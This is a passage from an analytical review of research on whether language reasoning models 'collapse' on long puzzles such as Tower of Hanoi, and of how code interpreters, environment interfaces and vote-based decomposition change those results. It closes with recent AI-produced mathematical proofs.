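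In a weaker, more plausible version of the idea, a model puts less work into each move when the task looks long, and so makes mistakes it would otherwise avoid. This would explain why it makes mistakes in the first 127 moves of an eight-disk puzzle but not in the 127 moves of a seven-disk one. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the full list fits within the limit and that a partial answer earns no credit, then checking whether both effort and accuracy rise. If they did, the collapse would have more to do with the model's habits than with its abilities.

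### People and error bars

Khan and colleagues also fault Apple for not testing people. Without a human baseline, they say, it is hard to know whether the failures are particular to these models or whether any step-by-step problem-solver would have the same difficulty. Marcus replies that we build machines to do what people cannot, that calculators do not make arithmetic errors, and that conventional programs solve Tower of Hanoi perfectly.

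That is a good reason not to rely on a language model for long calculations, but it does not answer the objection. Apple's claim is about reasoning, and if people who fully understand the puzzle also lose track over 255 moves, losing track is not a sign of failing to understand. But the comparison is not fair, because Khan and colleagues imagine someone planning the moves mentally, while a reasoning model can write out its work at length. A person with a pencil, plenty of paper and some patience might well finish the eight-disk puzzle.

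The complaint that Apple reports no confidence intervals is justified but affects only part of Apple's case. With 25 samples, a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be off by 20 percentage points. An error that large matters for the medium-sized puzzles, where Apple compares reasoning models with standard ones, but it cannot explain a fall from nearly 80% to almost zero.

### Newer models

In 2026, Utsho and colleagues repeated the text-only Hanoi test in a study of nine puzzles with graded difficulty levels. All six models reliably solved the first two levels, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 solved the fourth. GPT-5 Pro failed there, although it was the strongest model on Boolean satisfiability, which involves finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. The size at which a model fails on Hanoi is evidently not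 a good measure of its general reasoning.

These results extend Apple's finding to a later generation of models but do not settle its cause. Utsho and colleagues record a "collapse" when a model produces no complete, readable solution within its token budget, and a "fail" when it produces one that breaks the rules. They set the budgets high enough for the easier levels but did not raise them for the harder ones, so some models may have collapsed because they ran out of tokens. They also expect genuine algorithmic reasoning to degrade gradually and treat an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching. But under the p^m formula, which they also use, even a constant error rate produces an abrupt drop on Hanoi.

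Developers have since released stronger models, and the best may well handle more disks. That would show that the collapse point moves, as it already has for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 relative to the other models in the study. To find out why it moves, researchers would need to record where in the list the first error occurs and whether it occurs later as models improve.

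## Do tools remove the collapse, and does success with them count as reasoning?

Different tools can take over different parts of a puzzle. A code interpreter runs a program, which can search for a solution and write out every move. An environment interface makes one move at a time and returns the new position, but the model still has to choose the moves. An outer system can call a model many times, splitting the puzzle into small requests and correcting errors. Researchers have tried each of these on Apple's puzzles, with very different results.

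### Running code

Song, Yue and Zhang (2025), in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion*, gave a Python interpreter to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and to their standard counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3. Their abstract mentions three pairs, but they report results for two. They ran each model five times at each of six sizes, from N = 3 to N = 13. Without tools, no model solved any of the four puzzles at N = 9. The table shows how many of the five runs succeeded at that size when the model wrote a program and Python ran it.

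| Model | Tower of Hanoi | Blocks World | River Crossing | Checker Jumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (standard) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 (standard) | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 3 Thinking (reasoning) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With Python, every score in the table was the same at all six sizes, as you would expect if a program tends to work either at every size or at none. The collapse disappears on Tower of Hanoi because the model only has to write a short program found in many textbooks, and the number of disks doesn't affect that task. Blocks World is more informative because the tool did not make up for differences between the models. The reasoning models succeeded every time, while the standard models succeeded only once or twice in five runs.

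The River Crossing scores cannot be right as reported. Song and colleagues say they kept Apple's boat sizes, yet they report that R1 succeeded four times out of five at 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, where the puzzle is impossible with Apple's three-person boat. Either they used a larger boat or their checker accepted invalid solutions.

No run solved Checker Jumping, even with three checkers on each side. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that some hard reasoning tasks remain out of reach with tools. But three red checkers, three blue ones and an empty square have only 140 possible arrangements, and a breadth-first search would cover them instantly. Models that can write a Blocks World solver should be able to write that search at least occasionally. Twenty failures in twenty runs could as easily come from a fault in the prompt, the output format or the program that checked the answers.

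Song and colleagues also tried a scratchpad, which let a model spread its answer over up to five rounds and carry notes from one round to the next. With it, R1 solved Blocks World at N = 9 in four of five runs, but no model solved Tower of Hanoi with nine disks, even with the extra room to write.

Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, ran a cleaner comparison on two newer frontier models, Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8. In their task, a hidden formula combines many simple terms, each depending on three of 12 variables. The model is given the terms found so far and 32 examples of the formula's output, and must name the three variables in the next term. To do this, it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel that out. The answer is only three numbers long, so failures cannot be caused by having to write out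 a long list of moves.

The collapse also occurred in newer models than those Apple tested, and letting them run code still removed it. With 15 known terms and no tools, Sol was right in all ten attempts and Opus in six. With 255, Sol was right once in 100 attempts and Opus never. When the models could run code, Sol got 44 of its 46 completed attempts right with 255 terms, and Opus 49 of 50.

A further experiment, on two smaller Qwen reasoning models, shows that the tool helped by running the code. After a model had solved one step with code, the researchers left the working program and its output in the conversation, switched off execution and asked for the next term. Both models scored below 1%, and three chances to revise did not help. This resembles Apple's experiment with the Hanoi pseudocode, except that each model had written its own program. The result is good evidence for Khan and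 colleagues' claim that execution is the bottleneck, and equally for Apple's claim that models cannot reliably carry out a procedure they have in front of them.

### Keeping track of the position

If models fail mainly because they lose track of where the disks are, an environment that reports the disks' positions should help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Tower of Hanoi with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both in their non-thinking form. The model named a peg to take a disk from and a peg to put it on. The environment blocked illegal moves and returned the new position, and the model could see the full history of its moves.

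The models collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They also looped, returning to earlier positions and repeating the moves they had made from there. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time. Su and colleagues then compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices moved further from both. Su and colleagues conclude that the models follow fixed patterns, which succeed only when they happen to match the solution.

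Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact size at which the models failed could be partly chance. They also gave the interface only to standard models, and a reasoning model might work out the next move before making it. Even so, these two models could see the position and could not make an illegal move, yet they still chose badly, so losing track of the disks is not their main problem. Su and colleagues suggest that writing out the whole solution may even be easier than using the interface, because a model can reproduce a memorized sequence, while the interface makes it choose again at every position.

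Record-keeping tools can help in other games. *Clueing up LLMs with Tool-Augmented Deductive Reasoning* (2026) describes models playing the detective game Clue with a tool that keeps a table of the remaining possibilities. The table substantially improved long chains of deduction, although one of the two models, GPT-4o-mini, kept making wrong deductions at a similar rate. The contrast with Hanoi may arise because a Clue player has to remember many small conclusions over a long game, whereas a Hanoi position fits on one line and the difficulty is knowing what to do next.

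### Splitting the task and voting

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model, without a code interpreter, and had it choose one move per call. The prompt contained the current position, the previous move and a strategy for choosing the next one, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. The system passed that position to the next call and left out everything else.

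To catch errors, the system asked for each move several times and treated the replies as votes. It accepted an answer once that answer was three votes ahead of every other. It also threw away any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with each other (the worst case), then the chance of accepting the right move with a lead of k votes is

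P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If p is 0.999, a system that took the first reply every time would have essentially no chance of getting through a million moves. Requiring a lead of k = 2 raises the chance to about 35%, and k = 3 raises it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the method remains practical on very long tasks.

The error rate for a single move hardly changed as Meyerson and colleagues added disks. But in Apple's tests, Claude made mistakes on eight-disk puzzles in a stretch of moves that it usually got right with seven. Together, these results suggest that the trouble comes from producing all the moves in one continuous text, and that extra disks do not make each move harder. The comparison is loose because the models differ and Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy.

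What the result shows depends heavily on the strategy. A well-known strategy for an even number of disks is to alternate between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move with another disk. Following it requires no planning. The system's designers chose the strategy, divided the task and wrote the voting rule, and the model applied a simple rule a million times. Meyerson and colleagues say they wanted to isolate execution from insight, and they leave to others the question of whether models really reason.

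Voting also depends on the right answer being the most common one. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) applied the same approach to Checker Jumping, again with the strategy in the prompt. o4-mini handled most moves reliably, but with 12 or more checkers on each side it got a few of them wrong more than half the time, and on those moves more votes only confirm the mistake. With voting, it solved 76% of the puzzles with 11 checkers a side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. Letting it look eight moves ahead wherever its votes disagreed raised the figure for 13 checkers to 76%. Although too much context seems to cause mistakes, some evidently helps a model notice them.

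### Apple's reasons for banning tools

Shojaee and colleagues explain in the appendix to their revised paper that they wanted to assess how models reason, not whether they can produce a correct answer. Programs for these puzzles are well known and probably in the training data, so writing one is little evidence that a model understands the problem. This argument is strong for Tower of Hanoi, where Lawsen's models easily wrote a working program. It is weaker for River Crossing, where a model has to turn the safety rule into code correctly, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that many models cannot do this reliably.

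Shojaee and colleagues compare their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand. A student may object that software gives the answer instantly, but the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. The comparison is only partly fair, because a good integration problem has a short solution in which most lines involve a decision. An eight-disk Hanoi puzzle takes 255 moves, none of which requires a decision once the solver knows the rule, so it would mainly show the teacher which students can concentrate.

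Shojaee and colleagues also invoke the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for handling the symbols. People outside the room believe they are talking to a Chinese speaker, though the person inside understands nothing. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that a model could use tools effectively without understanding the problem. That is true, but the argument applies at least as well to their own test. The person in the room can follow a long procedure without error, and so would do very well on Tower of Hanoi if given the pseudocode. By the same argument, a perfect text-only score wouldn't prove understanding either.

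On these puzzles, a model that cannot reliably perform a series of steps can still write a program that does, contrary to their remaining argument that such a model can hardly be expected to write complex code. R1 failed Blocks World in text at N = 9 in all five runs, but wrote a program that solved it in all five.

Experiments in another paper support Apple's general worry. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave seven models 1,000 competition mathematics problems for which code is helpful but not sufficient. Access to a code interpreter raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. The researchers then had GPT-5 compare the reasoning in each model's solutions with and without code, using only problems the model had answered correctly. GPT-5 preferred the solutions written without code for five of the seven models. With code, the models made fewer arithmetic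 errors but more logical errors, and they tended to check many cases by computer and treat the result as a proof. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this "tool-induced myopia".

The average effect is small. GPT-5 preferred the solutions without code 52.4% of the time, and a language model is an imperfect judge of reasoning. The two exceptions were Claude Opus 4 and o4-mini, which corrected its own plan in Khan and colleagues' 20-pair test. The effect also looks more like a habit than a limit on ability, because when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to treat code as an aid to the argument, its reasoning improved and its accuracy did not fall. Still, a higher score with tools need not mean better reasoning. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026), a study of models that can crop or enlarge images, reports that models often call such a tool and then do not use what it returns.

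### What a program can show

A program can still be evidence of reasoning. A person who is asked for a thousand Hanoi moves and writes a script has noticed that the task is mechanical, stated its rules precisely and picked a method that will finish. Each of these steps can go wrong, and checking the result is a further skill, as GPT-4o's failure with 20 pairs showed. In Song and colleagues' Blocks World test, all the models had the same interpreter, so the gap between the reasoning and standard models must come from the programs they wrote. That gap is hard to explain unless writing the programs took some reasoning.

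A model that fails to write out a long solution may still understand the puzzle, just as someone who makes a mistake in a 40-digit multiplication may still know how to multiply.

Khan and colleagues propose testing every model both without tools, as Apple did, and with a standard set that includes a code interpreter and memory that persists between steps. They regard the tool-less score as a measure of "procedural friction and brittleness". The proposal is sensible because the two scores measure different abilities. A model that solves a long puzzle in text alone can carry out a procedure reliably, but one that fails may have either misunderstood the task or slipped while carrying it out. Success with code shows that the model can turn the task into a working program, which is stronger evidence of reasoning when the puzzle is unfamiliar.

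Testing models only with and without an interpreter is not enough to explain a difference between the scores. An interpreter takes over the search, the record-keeping and the writing all at once, and an improvement could come from any of them. Researchers could separate these effects by testing tools in stages, starting with one that only reports the position, as Su and colleagues did, then one that checks a finished plan without searching for a better one, and finally a full interpreter. Koplow and colleagues left a working program in the prompt and turned off execution, which isolates execution better than anything in Khan and colleagues' own experiments. Someone also has to read the programs, because a recalled solution and one the model worked out could get the same score.

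### New proofs and the "fundamental barrier"

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple do allow that tool use becomes valuable when no one knows an algorithm for the problem and the solver has to develop one. Open problems in mathematics fit that description, and AI systems solved several in 2026.

On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released its own proof about four hours later, according to 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains the problem through two formulas for a square table of numbers. Both pick one number from each row and column and multiply them, for every possible choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts some of them. There are quick ways to compute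 the determinant with additions and multiplications, and the two proofs establish that there are none for the permanent. Each proof comes with a version written for a computer to check. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge quoted by 张, said that the work went far beyond the techniques mathematicians had before.

*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found Anthropic's proof and wrote the 70-page paper. It also produced about 73,000 lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. 张 does not mention what tools the models had while searching for the proofs. That much Lean code is unlikely to be correct without running the checker many times, so at least this part of the work was probably not done in text alone.

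If "generalizable reasoning" includes solving problems that no one has solved before, these results are very hard to reconcile with the claim that systems built on language models face a fundamental barrier to it, because no textbook contained the answer and no known program could have produced it. The results are weaker evidence against a narrower version of Apple's claim, that a model working alone in text cannot carry out a long computation without errors. Koplow and colleagues cite OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a sign that models can reason beyond their training data. In the same paper, they show that the performance of two frontier models falls to almost zero on a routine calculation.

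There is no contradiction, because a search for a proof can fail many times as long as it succeeds once and a checker recognizes the success, whereas a single mistake is enough to fail one of Apple's puzzles. Opus 4.8, for example, got six out of ten answers right on the easiest version of Koplow and colleagues' task. If 60% is its true success rate and its attempts are independent, at least one of five attempts will be right 99% of the time, but all five will be right only 8% of the time.
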